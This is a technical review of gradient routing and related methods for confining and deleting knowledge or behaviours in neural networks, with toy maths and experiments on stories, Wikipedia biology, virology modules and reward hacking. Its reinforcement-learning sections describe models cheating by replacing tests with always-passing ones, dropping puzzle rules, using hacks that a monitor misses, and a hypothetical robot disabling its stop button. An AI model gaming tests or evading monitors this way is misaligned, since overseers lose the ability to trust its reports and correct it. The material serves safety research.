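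Driess and colleagues used the same kind of gradient block in their robots, but they applied it to all the data from the action expert, whereas gradient routing can apply different blocks to different data, such as a virology paper and a recipe.

### Absorption in a system with two weights

Suppose a system outputs (s + q)·x on forbidden examples, where the correct answer is x and x has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared error is then (1 − s − q)². The developer will keep the shared weight s and delete q after training. On examples labeled "forbidden", the program sets α to 0 for s, so only q learns. If both weights start at 0, q rises to 1 and s stays at 0.

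Some unlabelled forbidden examples now arrive. The program doesn't recognize them, so it lets them update both weights. But the output is already correct, so there is no error and neither weight gets a gradient. Deleting q then removes everything the system had learned about x. This is absorption, and it gives gradient routing an advantage over data filtering when labels are incomplete, because a filter would discard the labelled examples and train s on the unlabelled ones until s reached 1.

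The result depends on the order of the examples. If the unlabelled examples come first, s and q learn equal shares, as w and v did when they trained together before the edit, and each ends at ½. q then learns nothing more from the labelled examples, and deleting it still leaves 75% of the variance explained.

Real training mixes the two. If a fraction u of the forbidden examples has no label, q learns from all of them and s learns only from the unlabeled ones, so s ends at u/(1 + u). When a fifth of the labels are missing, s ends at 0.17, and after deletion the system explains 31% of the variance. When half are missing, it explains 56%.

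A deeper network can absorb more than this, because its weights multiply each other, so the route that has already learned more learns faster. Suppose the removable route is a·b and the shared route is c·d, and labelled data have already raised a and b to 0.5 while c and d are still at 0.01. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the weight it is multiplied by, so an unlabelled example now pushes a and b 50 times as hard as c and d.

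Absorption protects s only while q is present. Once the developer deletes q, the error returns to 1, and anyone who trains the system on forbidden examples will push s to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, s reaches 0.99 after 21 steps. A system that had never seen the examples would also need 21 steps, so the deletion meets Google DeepMind's gold standard. If the unlabelled examples had come first, s would start from ½ and need 18 steps.

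### Removing stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 28 million weights, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. They treated stories containing words such as "tree" or "forest", about a fifth of the total, as forbidden. Their procedure, called Expand, Route, Ablate, began by adding 64 neurons to each of the model's first five layers. The new neurons learned from every story in the normal way, but on forbidden stories the researchers multiplied the gradient for the original neurons in those layers by a number that depended on the word. The number was −0.75 for "tree", about 1 (which is ordinary training) for "the", and in between for "bird". Finally, they deleted the new neurons and repaired the damage with a few training steps on 64 permitted stories.

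The experimenters also hid the labels on some forbidden stories and treated those stories as permitted. Whenever any labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the error on forbidden stories more than data filtering did. This remained true after they retrained each model on 64 forbidden stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best.

DEMix, a rival design, helps to explain the result. It gives each kind of text its own expert and uses only that expert on that text. When labels were incomplete, deleting the forbidden-story expert removed none of what the model had learned about those stories. The expert for permitted stories had learned from the unlabelled forbidden stories, because the forbidden-story expert was switched off for them. So a module can only absorb what it helps to predict. In the two-weight system, switching q off on unlabelled examples would likewise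 leave an error that s would learn to reduce.

Gradient routing reduced the model's general ability, and routing more data reduced it further. The model continued a story about a kind girl named Lily with "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy."

The negative multiplier raises a further doubt about the results. In the two-weight system, an α of −0.75 for s would make s fall by 0.75 whenever q rises by 1. The output becomes correct at q = 4 and s = −3. After q is deleted, the system outputs −3x, with an error of 16, whereas a system that had learned nothing would output 0 and have an error of 1. A high error after deletion can therefore occur because training pushed the remaining part toward wrong outputs.

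Cloud and colleagues had a similar worry about an "internal tug of war" between the old and new neurons. Preliminary measurements suggested this wasn't the main explanation, because after deletion, the model did worse than a filtered one on unrouted words in forbidden stories but better on routed ones. But after they corrected for general damage, the model with complete labels resisted retraining only about as well as one treated with the unlearning method RMU.

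They also tried a model with 700 million weights. They picked 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "RNA" and "herpes", and routed the gradients for them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the whole model, raising the error more on general web text (by 1.94) than on a collection of biology papers (by 1.69).

After 32 repair steps on web text and some retraining on two of the biology papers, the error was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above on web text. An increase of 0.18 means the model gives the correct next word about 17% less probability on average. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation gave an increase of 0.17 on biology, so the effect wasn't confined to those words.

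### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) blocked the gradient at the weights instead of at the neurons' outputs. Their method, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. Blocking the gradient at an output also stops it from reaching earlier weights through that output, which disturbs the learning of weights that are supposed to learn. In addition, the weights that write a layer's result back into the model's running total can still learn from forbidden text.

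The other change was a separate treatment for text that a classifier is unsure about.

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forbidden | All | Removable only |
| Labelled permitted | Shared only | Shared only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Switching off the removable weights while training on permitted text trains the rest of the model to work without them, so deleting them does less damage.

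#### How much leaks

The researchers trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They left a chosen fraction of the Spanish stories unlabeled and measured leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as this one did after the removal.

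In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for missing-label rates of up to 40%. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. So even with 40% of it unlabeled, the model learned no more Spanish than an ordinary model would have if a filter had missed 0.8% of the Spanish text.

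Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues find this encouraging because other research suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so filters have to become more accurate. But their largest model here is tiny, and an eightfold range is weak evidence for how a model thousands of times larger would behave.

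To see whether absorption was responsible, the researchers took a model trained with perfect labels and measured how strongly each language would change each group of weights if nothing were blocked. Spanish text would change the removable weights much more than English text would. But both languages would change the shared weights by nearly the same amount, which seems to contradict the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as the size. Because this model had already sorted the languages correctly, the measurement shows how absorption continues, but not how it begins when labels are poor from the start.

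#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier, so some were wrong, and articles on other subjects could contain some biology. The baselines included a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

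The table gives each model's loss as a percentage of training. A loss of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same error with 38% less training. The last column gives the amount of biology text needed to bring the model's error on biology back to an ordinary model's level.

| Method | Loss on biology | Loss on neighbouring subjects | Loss on general subjects | Biology text needed to recover |
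|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |

Filtering improves performance on general subjects because the model gets the same amount of training on less text, so it sees more of the text that remains. Masking instead carries a penalty on general subjects, which the researchers report as 5% of training in one place and 6% in another. For a frontier model, a few per cent of training is a lot of money.

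The model treated with RMU needed only 13 million tokens to recover. The training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and an attacker had to supply two thirds of that amount to the masked model. The strictly filtered model required the same amount, so by this measure masking matches the gold standard.

The masked model started out slightly worse at everything, which might have slowed its recovery. To check, the researchers compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general ability. The masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its error fell faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been only superficially removed.

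A developer who wants to serve trusted users also cares how well the model works before deletion, and the default version did badly. Even with the removable weights in place, an ordinary model would have matched its biology performance with 85% less training. The removable part, one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, couldn't learn the subject well without help from the shared weights. When the researchers enlarged this part and let biology text train some of the shared weights, the figure before deletion fell to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering, so some biology had moved into the shared weights.

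### GRAM

The modules that Roland and colleagues add to a language model for access control work on a similar principle. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. GRAM keeps the MLP in each layer as the shared core and places one small extra block beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of whichever blocks are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

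Here E₁ is the core, which is always on. The other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0. GRAM doesn't use a learned router to choose between modules, so it avoids the routing problem that Zhuang and colleagues found in mixture-of-experts models.

On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together, and the module always learns. The core and the other shared weights learn from only some of these batches, in proportion to a setting called auxiliary spread. On general text, the core always learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is turned on and learns too. This trains the model to work with or without modules.

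#### What reaches the shared weights

*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, describes the shared weights as frozen during training on dual-use text. That description applies when the auxiliary spread is zero, but the experiments on real data used a spread of 0.5, so half of the virology batches also trained the shared weights.

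Researchers tested this setting on a model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories. Four of the 48 story topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. The researchers scored models by compute ratio, where 1 matches an ordinary model trained on everything. To test recovery of the deleted topics, they retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 excerpts from each topic.

| Method | Other stories | Topic with its module on | Topic deleted | Deleted topic after retraining |
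|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, spread 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, spread 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, spread 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The filtered models never saw the deleted topics, so their score of 0.78 is the baseline for the compensation share. At a spread of 1, the share is (0.89 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.5. Half of what the model learned specifically about these topics survived the deletion, so it was in the shared weights. At a spread of 0.3, the share is about 0. At a spread of 0, the model's scores on the deleted topics and on ordinary stories are both below the baseline, so some of the extra forgetting probably comes from the model being weaker overall.

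A spread of 0.3 therefore looks better than freezing the shared weights completely. Topic text also teaches ordinary language, and letting some of it update the shared weights improved the whole model without measurably leaking the topic. But a developer can't know the right setting in advance. Roland and colleagues found it by comparing against models trained on filtered data, and a developer would use GRAM to avoid training those models.

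The model still writes sensible stories after its alien module is deleted. In one prompt, a character called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model continues the story with a small glowing alien in his yard when the module is on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

#### Real subjects and larger models

In the main test, a model with 800 million weights was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had about 49 million weights. Deleting a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, with little loss on general text. With all the modules on at once,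 the model did as well on virology as it did with only the virology module on, although GRAM never had them all on during training.

To test recovery, the researchers retrained each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject, roughly 1.3% of the amount in the original training data. They made up to 200 passes through this text and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be uncertain about the forbidden subject, lost most of its effect. The test simulates an attacker with little data, and Roland and colleagues expect that with much more, even filtered models would partly recover.

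They repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on deleted subjects fell as models grew. A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general language skills from a virology paper, which they can also learn from general text. Larger models also learn virology, which a model without the module can't learn elsewhere.

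Recovery also got harder as the models grew, partly because of how the test was designed. The attacker always had half a million tokens while the training data grew, so the attacker's data fell from about 22% of the original text on a subject for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. A fairer comparison for the gold standard would increase the attacker's data as well. As Roland and colleagues acknowledge, these scores are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

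The results at 2 and 5 billion weights come from a single run each. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on, and the researchers traced this to a change in how the program summed gradients. To save memory, the program splits a large batch into pieces and sums their gradients before changing any weights. In the smaller runs, a sum could include pieces meant for different modules, so general text diluted what each module learned about its subject. The 5-billion run kept those pieces separate. In a test at 200 million weights, keeping them separate raised the score with the module on from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score after deletion about the same, at 0.69. Permitted text can therefore also leak into the modules, making them less useful without making the restriction less safe.

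#### The fivefold saving

The researchers compared five versions of the model, one with no sensitive subjects and four with one subject each. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, while GRAM needs one run in total. The researchers trained GRAM on slightly less text so that its run used the same compute as an ordinary one. If a developer wants every combination of the four subjects, filtering takes 16 runs and therefore 16 times as much compute as GRAM. If a developer only wants one model without virology, GRAM saves nothing, because a single filtered run uses the same compute.

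A simpler method saved as much as GRAM and did about as well in the main test. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. The frozen model had never learned the sensitive subjects, so removing an adapter left no knowledge of its subject. But the adapters didn't combine well, and with all four active the model got worse in every category, including general text. The method also needs a clean set of general text for the first stage.

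### Where the labels come from

Nearly all of these methods start from a decision about which text is forbidden. Cloud and colleagues used keywords, and Shilov and colleagues used the language of a story or Wikipedia's classifier. Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so a virology paper from a medical archive counted as virology, but a web page about influenza would have counted as general text. The filtered models they compared against would have trained on the same mislabelled text, so a close match between GRAM and filtering doesn't show that either one removed all the virology.

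Accurate labels are expensive. Shilov and colleagues cite the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*. To catch 98% of hazardous documents, it had to flag so many that 56% of the flagged documents were harmless, and filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. With gradient routing, a developer can label only the clear cases and rely on absorption for the doubtful ones. In the Spanish experiments, gradient routing helped most when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the forbidden text. When the classifier found all of it, filtering was at least as good.

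Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with incomplete labels by training a model of 400 million weights with half of the labels hidden. On unlabelled text, every module was on and every weight learned. After deletion, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, while filtering and the adapter method both scored 0.85 because they had treated unlabelled virology as general text. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99. To get this result, they had to shrink each module to an eighth of its usual relative size and make the core slightly smaller. They think absorption explains the result but haven't tested this directly.

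They hid these labels at random, as in the Spanish test. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as forum posts that describe a dangerous procedure in everyday words. If the labelled text is all formal papers, the module may not help much with the forum posts, so the shared weights would have an error to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such labelling errors among the open questions.

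Some evidence suggests that absorption extends beyond the labelled examples. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the single word "California" to one number in the internal state of a model with 303 million weights. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although their gradients had not been routed. Similarly, if the labels cover only papers, a module might also absorb what the model learns from unlabelled forum posts on the same subject. But a developer who tried to remove only the model's knowledge of California would presumably remove some of its knowledge of Texas as well.

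### Knowledge that overlaps

Deleting a subject is hard when permitted subjects rely on the same knowledge. In the Wikipedia test, the masked model lost 38% of its training on medicine, chemistry and the environment, whereas the weak filter lost 7%. Some of that loss is unavoidable because learning biology helps with medicine, but the gap between 7% and 38% comes from the method. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking is still the better tradeoff because it leaves less biology than either filter at any given level of medical knowledge. The GRAM experiments have no comparable number. Their score for general text combines web pages, code and papers, so a loss in immunology might not show up.

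Overlap can also defeat a restriction by letting the permitted data teach the forbidden skill. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of the handwritten digits 5 to 9 into a short code and then rebuild them. They then trained a new decoder on the code using all ten digits. It rebuilt 0 to 4 as accurately as 5 to 9, with an error of 0.08 for each group, although the network that made the code had never seen 0 to 4. Even perfect filtering did not stop that network from learning to encode those digits, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

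They also used gradient routing to train on all ten digits, assigning 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. The half for 5 to 9 rebuilt its own digits with an error of 0.08 and the others with 0.32. The separation worked only with an added penalty that kept the code small. Training on 5 to 9 alone with a weaker penalty gave errors of 0.11 and 0.27, so much of the separation came from the penalty. The same approach also separated the classes in photographs of 100 kinds of object, but accuracy fell significantly.

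Cloud and colleagues see the overlap between harmful and harmless knowledge as a reason to use gradient routing. General biology might teach a model enough to help with a weapon, but filtering out all of biology would make the model useless for the subject. Routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities and delete only those. They acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. None of their experiments separates a dangerous skill from the harmless knowledge behind it. The experiments by Shilov and Roland don't either, because they target whole languages, topics or fields.

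Deletion also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to be too.

### Whether developers will use it

Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM with the company AE Studio, says it has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. It calls the results preliminary and describes overlap as a deeper unsolved problem for both filtering and GRAM. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next word, which usually tracks practical ability but doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

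After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or erode the separation between modules. The two-weight system suggests that it depends on when the developer deletes the module. While q is present, s learns nothing from a stray virology example in the later training, because q already gives the right answer. Once the developer deletes q, s starts to learn from the same example.

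## Experiments with reinforcement learning, where one reward trains every part

The pretraining experiments used data that could be sorted in advance. Each text had a label, and every word in it had a correct answer that didn't depend on the model. In reinforcement learning, a system acts for a whole episode and then receives a reward. A policy-gradient method makes every action in the episode more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Suppose the warehouse robot stacks pallets all day, disables its stop button and earns 99 units instead of the usual 95. Training makes both the stacking and the disabling more likely by adjusting every weight that contributed to either. A developer who wants to confine the disabling to one module has only a label for the whole day.

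The system also generates its own training data, so a gap in the labels can grow. If a filter misses a few forbidden documents in a fixed dataset, their share of the text stays the same throughout training. But suppose a model trained with reinforcement learning starts out answering honestly 94% of the time and otherwise uses a trick that nobody notices. The honest answer gets a reward of 1 and the trick gets 1.1. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each answer by e raised to its reward and then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1, the trick makes up half of the answers after 28 rounds and 90% after 50.

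The reinforcement-learning experiments below are all model-free, the kind of learning in which Holtman thought feedback loops could be harder to rule out.

### A grid world with two goals

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a small task in which an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. An episode ends when the agent reaches either the diamond square, which the researchers wanted it to find, or the ghost square, which they wanted it to avoid. Each of these two squares has a fixed probability, called the oversight level, of being labelled. If the agent ends on an unlabelled square, the training program receives only the information that it reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares have labels, so it could learn to behave well only when someone can check.

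The network has two experts, one for each goal, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the next move. Reaching either square earns a reward of 1. When the agent ends on a labelled square, only the matching expert of the two learns, and an extra term trains the gate to favour that expert. When the square has no label, the whole network learns as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond expert.

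With an oversight level of 1%, the agent had some success. At 5%, it did about as well as agents trained by two other methods with six times as much oversight. One of these methods gave a reward of −1 for reaching a labelled ghost and 1 for reaching any other goal square. Agents trained this way learned to avoid labelled ghosts, but they went to an unlabelled ghost whenever it was closer than the diamond, because both gave a reward of 1.

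The other method discarded every episode that ended on an unlabelled square. Below 40% oversight, the agent never learned the task, however long it trained. At 10% oversight, neither square has a label in 81% of grids, so the filter keeps only the episodes from those grids in which the agent reached neither square.

The researchers also trained an agent on a random sample of episodes with every outcome visible, which the rules of the task don't allow. At 10% oversight, this agent needed three to four times as much training to match gradient routing, but it eventually did better. With its ghost expert removed, the gradient-routed agent almost never headed for the ghost, but it still walked into the ghost when the shortest path to the diamond led through it, since nothing in training had penalized reaching the ghost.

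The separation needed both the gate and the routing. When the researchers fixed the gate so that both experts always contributed equally, the experts specialized early in training but on average lost their specialization later, probably because both learned from every unlabelled episode, whichever square it ended on. A gate without routing did not make them specialize reliably either.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a square, from a disposition, which determines where the agent goes. They expect dispositions to be easier to confine to a module. But deleting a disposition leaves the capability in place, and more training on ordinary reward could bring the disposition back. The remaining module may also behave badly in situations that the deleted one used to handle. The diamond expert did not have this problem, but the grid is simple and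 the two goals are symmetrical.

### Reward hacking in language models

In language models, unwanted behaviour is often a shortcut within the task. One example is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as by changing the test that grades the work. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to this problem in models with up to 8 billion weights, compared with 273,000 in the grid-world network.

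Their method, GRAFT, freezes an existing model and adds two small groups of new neurons to every layer, the "retain" adapter and the "forget" adapter. Both are on while the model answers. A program called a monitor then checks each answer for hacks. Only the forget adapter learns from answers that the monitor flags, and both adapters learn from the rest. The researchers also train the retain adapter alone on some other examples, called anchors, so that the model can work without the forget adapter, which they delete at the end.

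Flagged answers update only half of the new weights, so without a correction the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones. Training would then indirectly favour hacks the monitor can't detect, even though the monitor never changes the reward. The researchers therefore doubled the forget adapter's update on flagged answers. The standard optimizer divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, which would have cancelled the doubling, so they based that estimate on the unaltered gradients.

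They also changed the average that the program subtracts from each answer's reward. Suppose the model gives four answers to a question, two flagged hacks that earn 1 and two honest attempts that earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts score 0.25 and −0.75, and the retain adapter receives more discouragement than encouragement. Leaving out the flagged answers gives an average of 0.5, so the honest attempts score 0.5 and −0.5.

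The adapters are separate neurons because LoRA, another common type, kept the behaviours apart less well. A LoRA adapter adds a correction to an existing weight matrix. If two unrestricted corrections apply to the same matrix, training on any unflagged answer changes both identically, just as w and v received equal gradients in the two-weight system.

#### A number puzzle with an editable test

In the largest reinforcement-learning experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a formula that reached a target. It returned a solution and the test that checked it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor detected every always-passing test and nothing else. After some preparatory training, the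 model cheated in 4.7% of its answers.

Reinforcement learning with no safeguard led the model to use always-passing tests in most of its answers. When the researchers penalized each flagged answer, these tests disappeared, but the model removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of its answers. A developer who saw only the monitor's results might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

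With GRAFT, the model cheated by using always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, and in 1.6% afterwards. This is below the initial rate of 4.7%, so the compensation share for cheating is 0 if the initial rate is the floor. On a version of the puzzle that doesn't allow cheating, the model solved 79% of problems, up from 60% before reinforcement learning, according to one table. That is a gain of 19 points, but the gain is about 16 points in the main text.

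In a control run, the researchers let both adapters learn from every answer and still deleted one at the end. The model solved as many puzzles but cheated in about 22% of its answers, so deleting half the new weights without routing is not enough to prevent cheating. Training on just the anchors, a set of ordinary programming problems, did not teach cheating but improved the puzzle score only slightly. GRAFT did about as well without the anchors as with them.

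This is good evidence that routing kept the flagged cheat out of the retain adapter. It is weaker evidence about the cheats that the monitor missed, because these did not become more common during training. The model could already get full reward with an always-passing test, so finding another method would not have raised its reward. The forget adapter therefore had little unflagged cheating to absorb.

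GRAFT's advantage also depended on how many prompts allowed cheating. When only half did, the other methods improved, and one of them, inoculation prompting, matched GRAFT on both cheating and puzzle-solving. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to cheat, or permission to do so, during training and removes it afterwards.

The forget adapter's effects sometimes extended to other tasks. On programming problems with editable tests, the model cheated 40% of the time with the adapter and 10% without it, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its program, which wasn't possible in the number puzzle. But when the researchers changed the wording and format of the prompts, the adapter made the model cheat noticeably more in only one of five variants. In the other four, deleting the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points,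 so it had also learned something useful.

#### Hacks that the monitor misses

Ward and colleagues tested undetected hacks more directly with a model of 135 million weights and six small tasks. In one, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and for questions about colour, each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" earns a further 0.1. The monitor flags the last three of these words but misses "indeed".

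A penalty on flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, penalties and filtering both removed the flagged hacks but left high rates of unflagged ones. The model trained with GRAFT learned both kinds, and deleting the forget adapter reduced both to lower rates than any other method did. The model still did better on the intended tasks than before training.

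The anchors came from the same tasks, but the forget adapter was off and flagged answers were penalized. One answer in five was an anchor, so the retain adapter learned from some penalties, but far fewer than in the comparison method. Without anchors, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two environments and below the starting level in a third. When the researchers limited the anchors to prompts that don't allow hacking, GRAFT still ended with no hacking, even with 16 ordinary examples for each anchor. They could not rule out that the anchors alone had produced the gains in performance.

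The researchers then made the monitor less reliable by having it flag only half, a quarter or a tenth of the hacks it could recognize. GRAFT led to less hacking than penalties at every level, but its performance on the intended task was often worse. In several tasks, it removed much of the hacking even when the monitor flagged only a tenth.

When the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could recognize, GRAFT still worked in two question-answering tasks, but in an arithmetic task the final model hacked about 60% of the time. They attribute the successes to the large proportion of hacks that the monitor could still flag. In the arithmetic task, up to about four fifths of the hacks were undetectable at the start of training after the swap. But the proportion was similar in the banana task, where GRAFT worked, so the starting proportion can't be the whole explanation. The researchers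 also say that, in general, GRAFT fails if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones.

GRAFT can also prevent a model from learning the intended skill. In one version of a sorting task, copying the list unsorted earned so much reward that the model did it on every prompt, which left no sorted lists for training to reinforce. Penalties did slightly better here because they reduced the reward for copying.

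#### Why unflagged hacks might stay out

When the monitor misses a hack, both adapters learn from that answer, so Ward and colleagues need to explain why the retain adapter learns so little. One possibility is that, as in the number puzzle, a flagged hack already earns so much reward that the model rarely tries others. Another is that the forget adapter makes all hacks likely, so an unflagged hack causes only a small update. A third is that the forget adapter absorbs the update because it already contains the relevant features.

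The number-puzzle explanation can't account for the small tasks in which the model kept using unflagged hacks throughout training. It also can't apply to a related experiment without reinforcement learning, in which the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of these. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with routing cheated on none of the 99 test tasks. Without routing it cheated on about 80%, and a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30%.

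Each method had only one training run, and the differences between methods were unclear when the model was not asked to cheat. Refusing to cheat when asked may also be undesirable, since the model is then ignoring its instructions. Labels chosen at random are easier to learn from than labels from a real monitor, whose mistakes depend on what it reads.

Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. In preliminary experiments, gradient sizes did not clearly separate the two adapters. Their reinforcement-learning monitors were also simple rules with blind spots the researchers chose. They picked tasks on which penalties fail and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. Each answer was a single response to a prompt, so the experiments did not test an agent that acts over many steps and receives one reward at the end.

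### Cutting the reward path entirely

GRAFT lets reward train the unwanted behaviour and then deletes the part that learned it. LawZero, a research organization, instead proposes a system whose central component never learns from the results of its own actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed collection of data. The training rule, consequence invariance, forbids any signal that depends on what happened after someone used a prediction.

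The rule applies to selection as well as gradient updates. Developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by checking which did better in use, so the rule would forbid the company's practice of keeping its most profitable editing program. If people later record what followed from a prediction, they can add the record to a larger dataset for a future training run, but only as another observation to explain.

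Suppose a published forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run would keep depositors calm, while a forecast of 95% would send them to the bank. Either forecast would be fairly accurate, so a predictor trained on its accuracy after publication could learn to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Under LawZero's design, the predictor estimates what each announcement would cause, and separate code chooses an announcement by written criteria that people can audit.

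Ordinary text could also teach a predictor to imitate people and their goals. The design therefore records most text as a claim somebody made, such as "Alice wrote that the bank is safe", and treats whether the bank is safe as a separate unknown. The aim is to train the predictor to explain what people write rather than continue it as they would.

Bengio and colleagues then try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

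$$\Pr[\text{dangerous predictor}] \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

They group all possible predictors by how far each is from the ideal one. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would need many mutually consistent underestimates of danger, and that C_bad is small because nothing in training rewards those underestimates.

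Neither number comes from an experiment. C_bad could be large if a feature that improves prediction happened to coincide with dangerous errors. The argument assumes that such accidental links are limited, and that the dataset and the predictor's starting assumptions are neutral. The step that converts text into claims and facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. The guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes or human misuse.

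One objection is that a useful agent needs some feedback from results. In the number puzzle, reward raised the share of problems the model solved, and Demski's two-stage account still lets the acting part learn from predicted reward. Bengio and colleagues put any agency in ordinary code around the predictor. The code can compare predicted consequences and block an action whose predicted risk of harm is too high. This allows planning, but the predictor can learn from a failed plan only when someone retrains it on a larger dataset.

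LawZero's predictor would predict that the warehouse robot earns more by disabling the button, whereas Holtman's edit would keep that information from the planner. Safety would therefore depend on the surrounding code classifying the disabled button as a harm. If a developer replaced that code with a network trained on actual earnings, there would again be a feedback path, this time outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to other work.

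### A proposed test for relocation

The language-model experiments measured whether a model still hacks, but not what happens to a confined skill when training discourages the use of its module. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose testing this by taking a model that keeps a particular skill in a labelled expert, training it further with a penalty whenever the router chooses that expert, and checking whether the skill degrades or moves to other weights. They note that penalizing a model's visible reasoning can move a behaviour out of view, and penalizing a module might have a similar effect.

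Watts and Sokol have not run the test. They predict that the skill would degrade in a model trained from the start to keep it separate, and that the result would be weaker in an ordinary model converted later. They describe the test as a worst case that real training should never resemble. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning could push skills out of their modules, and suggest preventing this by freezing weights, routing gradients and occasionally training the other modules to be worse at those skills.

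The two-weight system suggests that the result would depend on what the other weights can learn during the test. Suppose the removable weight q starts at 1 and the shared weight s starts at 0, and a penalty of μq² is added to the error (1 − s − q)². If s can't change, q settles at 1/(1 + μ) and the skill degrades. The system still explains 75% of the variance when μ is 1, and 36% when μ is 4. If s can learn from the same examples, any penalty above zero eventually takes q to 0 and s to 1, so the whole skill moves to the shared weight. When μ is 1 and each step is a tenth of the gradient, s reaches 0.95 after 40 steps.

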